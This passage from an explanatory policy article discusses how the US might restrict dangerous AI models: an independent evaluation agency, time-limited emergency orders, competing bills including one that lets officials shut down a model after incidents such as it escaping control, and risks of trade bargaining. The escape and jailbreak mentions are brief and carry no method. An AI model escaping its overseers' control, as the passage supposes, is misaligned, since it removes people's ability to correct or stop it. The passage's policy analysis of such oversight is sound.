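Rasser also wants to protect the agency from capture, meaning control by the companies or politicians it should resist. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, its funding would come from Congress instead of industry fees, and it would have to publish unclassified findings. The agency would build on CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. By Rasser's figures, that is about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Without more money, the agency would probably have to accept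 developers' claims or miss its deadlines, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model.

### Whether emergencies need open-ended discretion

Defenders of executive discretion argue that officials cannot wait for a hearing while hackers use a dangerous model, and that advance notice would give thieves a last chance to exploit it. These are good reasons to let officials act quickly and in secret, but weaker reasons to let an order continue without review.

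As a hypothetical with invented figures, suppose officials receive a report of a serious jailbreak. If the danger is real, leaving the model available does $200 million of harm a day until the developer fixes the jailbreak on day 18. Restricting the model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, whether or not the danger is real. An evaluator would need three days to find out whether it is real, and a court would need seven.

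| Procedure | Expected cost if the danger is 30% likely | Expected cost if it is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict at once, until day 18 | $900 million | $900 million |
| Restrict at once, and lift after three days if the alarm is false | $375 million | $188 million |
| Check for three days, then restrict if the danger is real | $405 million | $68 million |
| Wait seven days for a court, then restrict if the danger is real | $585 million | $98 million |

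In the second row, for example, the order lasts 18 days if the danger is real and three if it is not, so the expected cost at a 30% chance of danger is 0.3 × $900 million + 0.7 × $150 million = $375 million. Acting before the check is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds the daily cost of restriction divided by the daily harm, which here is $50 million ÷ $200 million, or 25%. If the harm were $2 billion a day, this threshold would fall to 2.5%. The emergency argument can therefore justify acting before the check, but if the check is reliable, it can never justify the open-ended order in the first row.

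American law has a procedure of this kind for secret surveillance. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court meets in secret and can end the surveillance. It usually hears only from the government and has approved the great majority of applications. A similar court for AI models should therefore also hear from the developer or an independent expert.

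Officials could get around a short time limit by renewing the order. Presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. A law on AI models would need to require new evidence for each renewal, preferably from someone outside the department that issued the order.

### The bills before Congress

The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to undergo assessments by private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. Commerce would have to publish its proposed rules and take public comments, so outsiders would know the criteria.

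The evaluators would be less independent of the government. A new under secretary for AI security would license them, and the commerce secretary, who also handles tariffs, would appoint that under secretary. Fixed terms of the kind Rasser wants would better protect the office.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic could therefore have defended itself in June by showing that the software flaws were publicly known, but not by showing that rival models could also find them.

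Rulemaking may also be too slow. Commerce would have 180 days to write its main rules, and Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in less time. Mark and Scher warned in 2025 that ordinary administrative procedure might not keep up with AI.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as the model escaping control or causing at least ten deaths. The order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress. A jailbreak that researchers found before anyone was hurt would probably not count as a serious incident.

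This bill would do little to prevent bargaining. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court. The order would have no expiry date, and allied governments and customers would have no right of appeal. The bill would also leave Commerce's export powers unchanged.

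Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would restrain officials much more. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, using casualty and damage thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would not defer to Commerce, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm users.

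An official seeking a trade concession would struggle to use such a procedure, because a judge would ask for evidence of danger. Allies would benefit less if Commerce could still treat a ban on foreigners as an export control and avoid the court. The draft also has a considerable safety drawback. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Evaluators could certify themselves, and a critic Hashim quotes points out that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving a model available.

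The idea of making officials go to court predates the June dispute, which gave Anthropic an obvious interest in limiting the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board that wanted to ban a film had to act quickly and take the case to a judge itself. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A law could follow *Freedman* and still allow a three-day emergency order before the hearing.

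In the autumn, none of these proposals looked close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws.

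Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was an unpublished one from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz described it as legislation on catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If the bill leaves out hacking, it would not cover the danger officials cited in June.

The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. Trump and the companies signed an accord on 29 September, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may find weaknesses that a government reviewer would miss, but they examine only the companies and have no authority to ask why officials cleared a model for one country and not another.

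### Limits of domestic law

Congress has power over foreign commerce, so it could forbid officials from imposing or lifting a model restriction in return for an unrelated concession. Officials could still make such deals privately, because Congress could not monitor every conversation between trade negotiators and foreign ministers. Courts are also reluctant to supervise diplomacy, and a president who is barred from using one legal power can often use another. For example, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, he imposed new ones under a different law.

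Foreign governments have further reasons to doubt an American statute, since the next Congress could repeal it and they might have no right to enforce it. Rasser accepts that allies are looking for alternatives because American export decisions have become unpredictable, and hopes that a review open to court challenge would bring some of them back. He proposes that governments first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. Allies would therefore have a part in the findings long before they had any say over access.

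Disclosure to Congress could reveal some bargains. The Case-Zablocki Act already requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements, including, since 2023, important non-binding ones. Lawmakers could extend it to any foreign concession that officials accept while a request for model access is pending. That would make a written trade deal hard to hide, but officials could still avoid disclosure through an oral understanding between two ministers, because there would be no text to send.
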